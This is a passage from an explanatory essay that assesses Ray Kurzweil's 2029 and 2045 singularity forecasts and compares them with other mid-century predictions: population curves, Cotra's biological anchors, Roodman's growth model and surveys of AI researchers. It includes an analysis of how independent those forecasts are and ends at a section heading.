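AI has improved enormously since then. The best systems of late 2026 can hold long, fluent conversations, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. As recently as 2024, the NZ Herald wrote in an interview with Kurzweil that the world was still waiting for a machine to discover its own mathematical theorem. According to the same article, leading AI researchers responded with "polite snickers" when Kurzweil repeated his forecast to them in 2006. Geoffrey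 Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, had dismissed the 2029 date too, but by 2024 he thought it "no longer looks so silly".

None of this settles the bet, because a judge with two hours can look for the odd mistakes that AI systems make and people don't. A computer would also give itself away by solving a hard equation in seconds, so it must hide some of its abilities to win. A system could therefore be better at mathematics than any human and Kurzweil could still lose the bet. Barnett (2020) put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

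Kurzweil gets less credit for the method than for the date. The breakthrough came from neural networks, programs that learn from examples, rather than from reverse-engineering the brain. A network shown thousands of photos of cats learns to recognise a cat, without anyone working out how the brain does it. Researchers had known the idea for decades, but it began to work very well in the early 2010s, once they had enough internet data and computing power. Kurzweil was partly right about the method. In 1999 he predicted that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, at a time when many experts would have dismissed the idea. But he expected the same of genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution and have mattered much less.

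AI's progress didn't come from the cheap hardware he forecast either. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a brain by the early 2020s, but at late 2025 prices it cost about $57,000 in chips alone. AI companies compensated by buying huge numbers of chips. If AI reaches human level by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date, but that would be poor evidence for the price curve on which his 2045 forecast depends, because computing was far more expensive than he expected.

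### How close is the merger?

Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s doctors will send nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, through the bloodstream into the brain. They would link the neocortex, the outer layer that handles language and abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The cloud would act as extra neocortex, and a person would experience its output as their own thinking. Letters from Prometheus puts the connection Kurzweil envisions at a few million to a few tens of millions of channels.

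Today's brain-computer interfaces instead use electrodes that surgeons place in or on the brain, usually to help someone who is paralysed. Software translates the brain's signals into cursor movements or text. The implant made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink has 1,024 electrodes. The first patient received one in January 2024, and the company said in September 2025 that twelve people had one. The first patient could move a cursor at about eight bits per second, slightly slower than a healthy person with a mouse.

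Engineers would have to double the number of channels about every eighteen months to get from a thousand to ten million by 2045. That's fast, but electronics has done it before. Working out what to send through the channels is harder. Moving a cursor only requires reading a few signals from the part of the brain that controls movement. To add thoughts, a device would also have to write to the brain in patterns the neocortex could use, and nobody knows what those are. The NZ Herald's article notes that Kurzweil and others who share his view struggle to explain how consciousness would merge with a machine. Healthy people would also have to want the procedure, and regulators would have to approve it for them.

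The computer scientist Peter Denning considers the merger unlikely. In *Three AI Futures*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that Kurzweil relies on three doubtful assumptions. The first is that language models, the technology behind chatbots, can develop into general intelligence even though they make things up. The second is that a new technology will be ready whenever an old one reaches its limits. The third, which Denning considers the most serious, is that intelligence is computable at all. He says we don't know how to represent people's practical skills, common sense and background understanding of situations in a form a computer can process.

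All three assumptions concern whether machines can become intelligent, so they challenge the 2029 date more directly than they challenge the merger. Recent results in mathematics count against the first, at least where a computer can check the answer. The history of chips gives mixed evidence on the second. Graphics chips took over when ordinary processors slowed down, but price-performance has not sped up as Kurzweil's forecast requires. The third is hard to test because people keep disagreeing about which skills a computer has really acquired. Denning's own worry is that companies and governments will hand more and more decisions to automated systems that can't care about anyone.

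Even if Denning is wrong on all three points, the merger still needs a safe way to connect millions of brain cells to a computer. This is as much a medical problem as a computing one, and Kurzweil tends to push back the dates of his medical forecasts. His best-known one concerns longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to your remaining life expectancy for every year you live. Between 2001 and 2026, he moved its date back by 21 years. Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, found that Kurzweil expected it within ten years in 2001 but was saying 2029 by 2016. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicted that the most diligent people would reach it around 2030. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reports that he gave 2032 in interviews that year.

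Kurzweil is optimistic because he thinks AI can simulate biology and so test drugs in hours instead of years. That could speed up research considerably, but only trials on people can show whether a simulation correctly predicts what happens in a real body. Gefen (2026), in *By 2032, we will defeat aging*, describes scientists as intrigued but far from convinced. According to Hopewell, Aubrey de Grey, himself a longevity campaigner, puts the odds at only about even by the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

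### What has he changed since 2005?

Kurzweil has kept both of his main dates. He repeated 2029 and 2045 in his 2024 book, and ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (September 2026) reported that he was standing by them. He has, however, lowered the predicted gain in human intelligence from a billionfold to a millionfold.

The older figure compares machines with all of humanity, while the newer one compares a person with their own unaided brain. If ten billion people each gained a million times the computing power of a brain, the total would be 10³² calculations per second, a thousandth of the 10³⁵ in the 2005 calculation. With spending at $1 trillion a year and a doubling every 1.7 years, a year's production would reach even this lower target only around 2075, about 30 years after Kurzweil's date.

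Letters from Prometheus notes that the 2024 book still relies on the growth of price-performance but gives no figures for its future course, so there is no new calculation to check. In an interview with the NZ Herald, Kurzweil held up a chart of computing power per dollar, with a line rising diagonally, and said it showed why the singularity was only 20 years away. If the chart used his usual logarithmic scale, a straight diagonal would fit the recent data better than his old curve does, but it wouldn't produce the 2045 date.

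### How accurate were his earlier predictions?

Kurzweil often defends his forecasts by pointing to his record. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil 2010), he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his late-1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning only a few years off, which gives his well-known score of 86%. He rated 17 of the rest as partly correct and three as wrong.

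Kurzweil grades his own predictions generously. For instance, he predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he scored this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. That reading is defensible, but most people in the 1990s would have pictured something else.

For a more independent test, the researcher Stuart Armstrong split the same book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that they judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers, recruited separately, rated 30% true and 57% false. In 2020 volunteers did the same for 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and Letters from Prometheus reports that they found 24% accurate and 67% false.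 Several of the clearest failures were about virtual reality, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images.

In 2022, Luu found a still lower share accurate, at 7%. He graded the Wikipedia list of predictions cited in an article that had publicised the 86% score.

| Who graded | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
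| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | not given |

Much of the spread comes from how the forecasts were graded. If a forecast depends on an earlier one that failed, counting them separately produces two errors instead of one. Some of the volunteers may not have known that a technology already existed, which would make them too harsh, and Luu graded a different list on his own. But it is hard to see how these problems could explain a drop from 86% to 42%, let alone to 30%, and Kurzweil is the least impartial grader of his own forecasts.

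Armstrong points out that Kurzweil's predictions were specific, so getting even 30% of them right is much better than chance. He calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. Luu gave other futurists grades similar to Kurzweil's, with 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. He gave 50% to the software engineer Steve Yegge, who wrote about his own industry.

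Kurzweil's admirers say that he is usually right about the direction and too early about the date. Letters from Prometheus takes this view and adds that many of his failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020. Nobody seems to have regraded the full list to check, and predictions of this kind tend to look better with time because technologies rarely disappear once they exist. If the pattern is real, it suggests adding some years to his dates, and more years the further ahead he looks. By the volunteers' grading, his accuracy fell from 42% for predictions about ten years ahead to 24% for those about twenty years ahead, and in 2005 he was predicting the merger forty years ahead.

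## Which other forecasts point to mid-century, and how were they made?

Many other forecasters also expect a break near the middle of this century. Some reached their dates as Kurzweil did, by comparing computers with the brain. Others fitted curves to the history of population or output and looked for the year in which the curve goes to infinity. Several teams surveyed AI researchers. These forecasts predict different things. Most of the fitted curves end in a mathematical singularity, while the surveys concern when machines will be able to do people's work, which might or might not cause a singularity in any sense.

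### Comparing computers with the brain

Hans Moravec, whose retina-based estimate of the brain's speed Kurzweil borrowed, made a similar forecast earlier, in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He put the brain at 10¹³ calculations per second, extended the trend in computer prices, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed by about 2030. In a 1998 article, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he raised the brain estimate tenfold but brought the date forward to the 2020s, because computers had begun to improve faster. He expected robots to reason as well as people by about 2040.

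Moravec's hardware forecast came true. According to Epoch AI's chip data, by the end of 2025 $1,000 bought more computing power than his 1998 estimate for a brain. Kurzweil's forecast failed on the same data because his brain estimate was a hundred times higher. Moravec was also more cautious about predicting infinite growth. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) notes that Moravec built a model in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date, but thought its assumptions too optimistic.

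Vinge's forecast of 2005 to 2030 involved much less calculation. He wrote in 1993 that steadily improving hardware made superhuman intelligence likely within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year promise for three decades, so he gave specific calendar years to keep his forecast from shifting as time passed.

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a 2020 draft for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is far more detailed than Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts. They asked when a computer could run as fast as a brain, while Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. According to a later Open Philanthropy report, she meant AI that makes world output grow by about 20 to 30% a year, so she was forecasting a singularity in the economic sense.

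Nobody knows how much computing such training would take, so Cotra used several reference points from biology. The lowest is the computing that one brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ calculations. The highest is all the computing that animal nervous systems have done during evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ calculations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which start from the training that existing neural networks need and scale it up to a network comparable to the brain. For each estimate, she worked out when a developer could afford that much computing, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets. She then combined the answers into one probability curve.

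*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* tabulates Cotra's results. Her best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. The median was 2090 under her conservative assumptions and 2040 under her aggressive ones. In 2022 she changed her own median to 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation.

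The highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, so the date of 2050 depends heavily on how much weight she gave each. Readers can see those weights in her calculation and replace them with their own, but the calculation doesn't show which anchor is right.

### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a formula in *Science* under which the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday.

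They began with a difference between people and fruit flies. Flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so they multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. Von Foerster and his colleagues therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population. They fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

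N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to one that the population is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left. In 1960, with 67 years to go, that gives 2.7 billion. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time, which makes this hyperbolic growth.

The estimates typically lay within 7% of the curve, and the margin of error on the end date was five and a half years. The researchers calculated that Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his own day to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They wanted to show where the trend led and did not expect the population to become infinite. They recommended lowering the average to a little over two children per family.

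For decades the actual population exceeded the formula's values. The table gives the formula's mid-year value for each year in which the world reached another billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |

In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* But its growth rate had peaked in 1970, at 2.1% a year, according to Johansen and Sornette (2001) in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. By 1987 the formula required growth of 2.5% a year, and the population was growing by about 1.8%. The total stayed ahead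 of the forecast for almost a quarter of a century after growth began to slow, so checking only the total would have hidden the forecast's failure. About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026.

### Why did the population curve fail?

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained why population should have followed such a curve. In his simplest model, people live at subsistence level, so better technology soon leads to more people instead of richer ones. Each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, which everyone can then use. A population twice as large therefore produces twice as many ideas, so technology and population both grow at twice the percentage rate. In symbols, dL/dt is proportional to L², where L is the population, which gives almost exactly the 1960 curve.

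Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate rose roughly in line with population. He also used something close to a natural experiment: after the last ice age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa, and from each other. As the model predicts, technology advanced faster in the regions with more people. Population isn't the only difference between Tasmania and Eurasia, but the ordering still supports the model.

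The loop requires better technology to lead to more people, which it stopped doing in the twentieth century. As families became richer and more children survived, parents chose to have fewer. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth falls once incomes are high enough.

*End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post about the formula, blames the failure on a missing limit on resources. Some limit would certainly have applied eventually, because the formula required population growth of more than 4% a year from 2002, a rate even the fastest-growing countries have rarely reached without immigration. But scarcity didn't cause the actual slowdown, since birth rates fell while food per person was rising.

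### How did Johansen and Sornette get 2052?

Johansen and Sornette, both physicists, updated the population curve and added economic data. They used United Nations population figures from the year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output for the same period, and share indices, including a version of the Dow Jones that extends back to 1790. All of these had grown faster than exponentially. When the physicists fitted a simple hyperbolic curve, it reached infinity in 2078 for population and in 2067 and 2068 for the two main American share indices. They considered these dates unreliable because the data scatter widely around the curve.

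To get a firmer date, they assumed that some of the scatter is a regular pattern of swings that become shorter as the end approaches. Similarly, if each bounce of a ball lasts 80% as long as the one before, infinitely many bounces fit into a finite time, and someone who times the first few can calculate when the ball will come to rest. Physicists call such swings log-periodic because they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of the time remaining. In the population data, each swing lasted about 2.8 times as long as the next. If one peak came 280 years before the end, the next would come 100 years before it, then 36, then 13.

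Adding the swings moved the best-fitting end date for population from 2078 to 2056. Johansen and Sornette then repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, with a few points added or removed at either end. Seven gave dates within ten years of 2052, and a related fit to the Dow Jones gave 2053.

That margin is much too narrow. It measures how far the date moves when they drop a few data points, assuming the swings are real. Their population series has only four points between the years 0 and 1500, while the curve has seven adjustable numbers. The same equation had a second solution, which ended in 2079. The fitted curve for the Dow Jones had the index reaching 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but it first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024.

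Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970. They argue that real systems never reach infinity because friction becomes dominant near the end, so the slowdown could mean that the transition has begun. This is possible, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because either faster or slower growth would count as support.

They don't claim to know what would follow. The possibilities they suggest include a severe recession, an economy in balance with nature, and a wealthy minority living in fortresses with everyone else outside. The last would be a form of stratification.

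### Curves fitted to world output

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divided the history of world output into three periods of roughly steady exponential growth, rather than a single accelerating curve, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). The periods were based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before, and each period multiplied world output by a few hundred. If industry follows the same pattern, a new period could begin some time this century. A hundredfold speed-up from today's pace would double world output about every three months.

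Hanson forecasts a singularity in the economic sense, without infinite growth. His date is rightly imprecise, because he had only two earlier transitions from which to predict the next.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, used more advanced statistics. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), he modelled world output since 10,000 BCE as a partly random process. The growth rate tends to depend on the level of output, while luck, such as a plague or a good run of inventions, pushes output off its expected path. He estimated both effects from the historical record, then projected many possible futures from 2019 output. Nearly all of them reached infinity, half of them by 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by his colleague Tom Davidson, adds that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year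 by 2043. A new version of Roodman's paper (Roodman, 2026) still has a median of 2047.

The model fits history well, perhaps too well. Most past observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, but only about a fifth should if its level of randomness were right. This may be partly because figures for the distant past are smooth estimates that leave out many of the real ups and downs.

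Roodman himself calls an inevitable explosion implausible. When he adds natural resources that growth can use up to his model, the infinities disappear and an explosion can turn into a collapse. His article for Open Philanthropy concludes that "any system whose rate of growth rises with its size is inherently unstable", which is a weaker but more convincing claim than a forecast for 2047.

The failure of the population curve is also a serious problem for the output curves. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so world output grew mainly because the population did. A record that starts in 10,000 BCE therefore largely reflects Kremer's loop, which stopped working in the twentieth century. Output has continued to grow because each person produces more, but its growth rate has fallen from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% now. Roodman accepts that a model with several variables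 might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades.

In *1960* (Alexander, 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the singularity was cancelled when population growth slowed, but that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers, so that richer societies produce more ideas without having more children. Johansen and Sornette also show that growth can explode with a constant population if existing knowledge and capital together contribute enough to research.

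These arguments could justify the shape of the output curves, but not the dates. Data from thousands of years of farming and two centuries of industry produced the year 2047, and they contain almost no information about when AI will be able to do a researcher's job.

### What do AI researchers expect?

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. In their results, published in 2014, the median date was 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Another 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any intellectual task. People who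 choose that field are presumably more likely to think it will succeed. The most-cited authors' median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years (by 2043). For 99% of tasks, the median was 50 years (by 2068). Respondents thus expected going from 90% to 99% to take about as long as reaching 90%.

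Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest series of surveys, beginning with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Her team writes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and the team fits a smooth curve to them. It then averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

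| Survey run in | People who replied | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

About 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part. Their views may differ from those of the other 85%, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey gives good reasons to think the effect on the results is small. The invitation described the topic only vaguely, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

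### Why is one date 2047 and the other 2116?

The 2023 survey first asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", then asked the same about every occupation. The forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. It ought to have been no later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

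For both questions, respondents were told to consider only what would be feasible and to ignore adoption. The gap between 2047 and 2116 therefore shouldn't be read as a period of gradual adoption after a sudden technical break. Some respondents may have counted adoption anyway, but we can't tell from the survey how many did.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they don't know what caused the gap, but they list several possibilities in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to go. Picturing a surgeon might make full automation seem further away than the abstract phrase "every task" does. Respondents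 may also have thought of physical work when asked about jobs, but not when asked about tasks.

Other changes in wording also had large effects. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and their combined date for every task was 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, and their combined date was 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

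The average date of 2116 for occupations also falls between two groups with opposite views. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the individual answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found one large group who thought full automation almost impossible by 2080 or 2100, and another who thought it almost certain. When he combined the answers about tasks and occupations, he got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that others had quoted the earlier date, for tasks, far more often than the later one, so the researchers' apparent agreement on mid-century depends partly on which question is quoted.

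The framing gap is a reason to distrust both dates, and the respondents' shorter forecasts suggest that the later one may be too late. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27. AI systems had done both by the autumn of 2026. When asked which jobs would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named ones in computing and mathematics.

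The respondents also did not think that human-level machines would immediately cause a singularity. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median respondent gave a 20% chance of a dramatic acceleration in technological progress within two years of machines surpassing people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. So even respondents who accepted the 2047 date for such machines could expect a singularity to come decades later.

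A newer survey gives a similar date for a somewhat easier milestone. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, defined by performance in non-physical jobs only. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 2047. Other groups expect it much sooner. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the project's forecasting survey for 2025 had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task.

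### The forecasts side by side

Dates in the table are medians or 50% chances unless it gives a range or a margin of error.

| Forecast | Method | Main inputs | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960 | Hyperbolic curve | 24 estimates of world population | November 2026 ± 5.5 years |
| Moravec, 1988 and 1998 | Computers compared with the brain | Retina, price of computing | Hardware by 2030, later the 2020s; human-level robots about 2040 |
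| Vinge, 1993 | Judgement | Trend in hardware | 2005–2030 |
| Hanson, 2000 | Sequence of exponential modes | World output since prehistory | Some time this century |
| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | Curve with log-periodic swings | World population, share prices | 2052 ± 10 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2014 | Survey | 170 experts | 2040 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2019 | Survey | People at three AI conferences | 2043 for 90% of tasks, 2068 for 99% |
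| Cotra, 2020 | Cost of training compared with budgets | Biological anchors, hardware prices, algorithms, spending | 2050, later 2040 |
| Roodman, 2020 | Partly random growth model | World output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2024 | Survey | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 for every task, 2116 for every occupation |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Survey | Panel of experts | 2050, if before 2100 |

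## Is the agreement on mid-century independent evidence?

Kurzweil's forecast and the eleven others described so far are probably worth only two or three independent forecasts. Many use the same data and the same idea of what drives progress, and later forecasters had often read earlier forecasts. Several also give dates for quite different events. The agreement has weakened since 2022 because forecasters who follow AI news closely have moved their dates much earlier, while others have stayed near mid-century.

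### What would count as independent?

Suppose three friends tell you that a train leaves at 9:40. If one asked a guard, another checked the timetable and the third takes that train every day, you can be fairly sure of the time. But if all three read the same timetable, a single misprint would mislead them all, and asking a fourth person who had read it wouldn't help.

Two forecasts are independent if learning that one is wrong doesn't change how likely the other is to be wrong. The forecasters must use different data and different assumptions about what causes the change, and they must not know each other's answers. A practical check is to look for news that would force both of them to change their dates.

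### Which forecasts share their inputs?

Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts are not independent of each other on any count. Both extended the trend in computer prices until machines matched the brain's computing power, and Kurzweil took one of his estimates of that power from Moravec's work on the retina. If the retina is a poor guide to the rest of the brain, both forecasts are less reliable.

Cotra's forecast depends less on theirs, because it also accounts for training costs, algorithms and budgets. But she still needed the price of computing and an estimate of the brain's speed. Her estimate was 10¹⁵ calculations per second, between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out that models like hers assume that enough computing to match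 a brain will produce general intelligence, which nobody has demonstrated.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call this type of argument "Moore's law hence AI". They accept it only if the forecaster also shows that AI needs no new insights, because people can predict the results of steady work far better than they can predict when a new idea will arrive. Kurzweil, Moravec and Cotra could all be wrong about whether AI needs new insights.

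Their errors differ, though. Chips have improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected, which pushes his billionfold threshold towards the end of the century. Cotra's date moved earlier over the same years. Sarma and colleagues attribute such revisions to algorithms improving and training budgets growing faster than the original model assumed.

The curves fitted to history share a different weakness. Johansen and Sornette updated the population curve of 1960, so they already knew what date it gave. Roodman used world output, which for most of history largely followed population. All of these curves assume that more people or more output lead to more new ideas, which in turn drive further growth, so the slowdown in population growth undermined all of them at once.

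Hanson's sequence of growth periods uses much the same history without the feedback. Armstrong and Sotala tested the model by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Some historians, for example, might think that the Industrial Revolution depended on a religious upheaval that could easily not have happened. Hanson's model doesn't account for such chance events, since the next period arrives roughly on schedule. Moore's law did better on the same test, because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe.

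The best case for independence is therefore a pair of forecasts from different groups, such as Cotra's and Roodman's. They rely on different data. Roodman uses world output since 10,000 BCE, while Cotra's calculation uses inputs such as chip prices. Both produced their forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2020, so they may have known each other's results, but Roodman's statistical fit left him little room to adjust the date. Later news also affected their forecasts differently. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, while Roodman's 2026 version still gives 2047. His date hasn't changed partly because his data contain almost no information about AI, which makes his forecast more independent but not more reliable.

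Survey respondents may have absorbed published dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 50% chance of human-level machines by around 2040 to 2050. Kurzweil's 2045 is in the middle of that range, and the survey was conducted seven years after his book came out. But if researchers were repeating a famous date, the wording of the question should hardly matter. In Grace's 2023 survey, asking for a year instead of a probability changed the combined date for the same milestone by 17 years. Many respondents probably had no firm date in mind, although such people may also be the most likely to rely on a number they have heard.

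### How much are twelve forecasts worth?

A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a set of forecasts. Suppose there are n equally reliable forecasts of the same event, and the average correlation between their errors is r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always match. The effective number of independent forecasts is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

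The formula is based on how much averaging reduces error. Let σ² be the variance of each forecast's error, which is the square of its typical size. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average of n forecasts has a variance of σ²/n. If the errors have correlation r, the shared part doesn't cancel, and the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is how many unrelated forecasts would give an average with the same variance.

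For five forecasts correlated at 0.8, the formula gives 5/4.2, or about 1.2.

| Forecasts | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 12 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.8, then, no number of further forecasts would ever be worth more than one and a quarter independent ones.

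Nobody can measure the correlations between the forecasts' errors until the events happen, so any figure for them is a judgement. The twelve forecasts fall into three groups of four. Kurzweil, Moravec, Vinge and Cotra relied on trends in computing. Von Foerster, Hanson, Johansen and Sornette, and Roodman used the history of population or output. The other four are surveys. If errors correlate at 0.8 within each group and 0.3 between groups, the average correlation is about 0.44 and the twelve forecasts are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones. That number rises to 3.5 if the correlation between groups is zero and falls to 1.6 if it is 0.5.

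Shared errors also make forecasts agree more closely, which can look like accuracy. Suppose each forecast is typically wrong by 20 years. Two forecasts with independent errors would typically differ by about 28 years, but two whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 would differ by only about 13. We should therefore expect forecasters who share their inputs to cluster tightly, whether or not they are right.

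### Do people predict what they hope to live to see?

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. The dates they gave tended to fall around their own seventieth birthdays. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, generalized this pattern into a law and named it after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the Maes-Garreau law, people expect that a technology they hope for will arrive just before they die.

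Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. In a collection of 95 dated predictions, they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is close to chance, since dates scattered evenly over sixty years would put about 17% in any ten-year window.

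The law doesn't fit the best-known mid-century forecasters well either. Kurzweil and Moravec were both born in 1948, so Kurzweil would turn 97 in 2045 and Moravec would turn 92 in 2040. The law fits Kurzweil's medical forecast better. He expects longevity escape velocity around 2032, when he would be 84, and if that happened he could expect to see 2045.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different tendency in the 95 predictions, 34 of which put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. A date in that range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make their work seem important but too far off to be proved wrong for most of a career. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

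The paper's better-known claim, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were in both groups, so the comparison was partly between predictions by the same people. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

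Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who made them. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for researchers working on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Each group contains few predictions, but people who have built their careers or reputations on AI arriving seem the most likely to predict it within that range.

A habit of always naming a date about twenty years away doesn't explain the mid-century cluster, because the dates stayed near 2045 as the years passed. In 1998 Moravec put human-level robots 42 years ahead, and in 2005 Kurzweil put the merger 40 years ahead. Cotra was looking 30 years ahead in 2020, and Grace's respondents 24 years ahead in 2023. If Kurzweil had followed the twenty-year habit, he would have chosen 2025.

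### A famous date and forgotten ones

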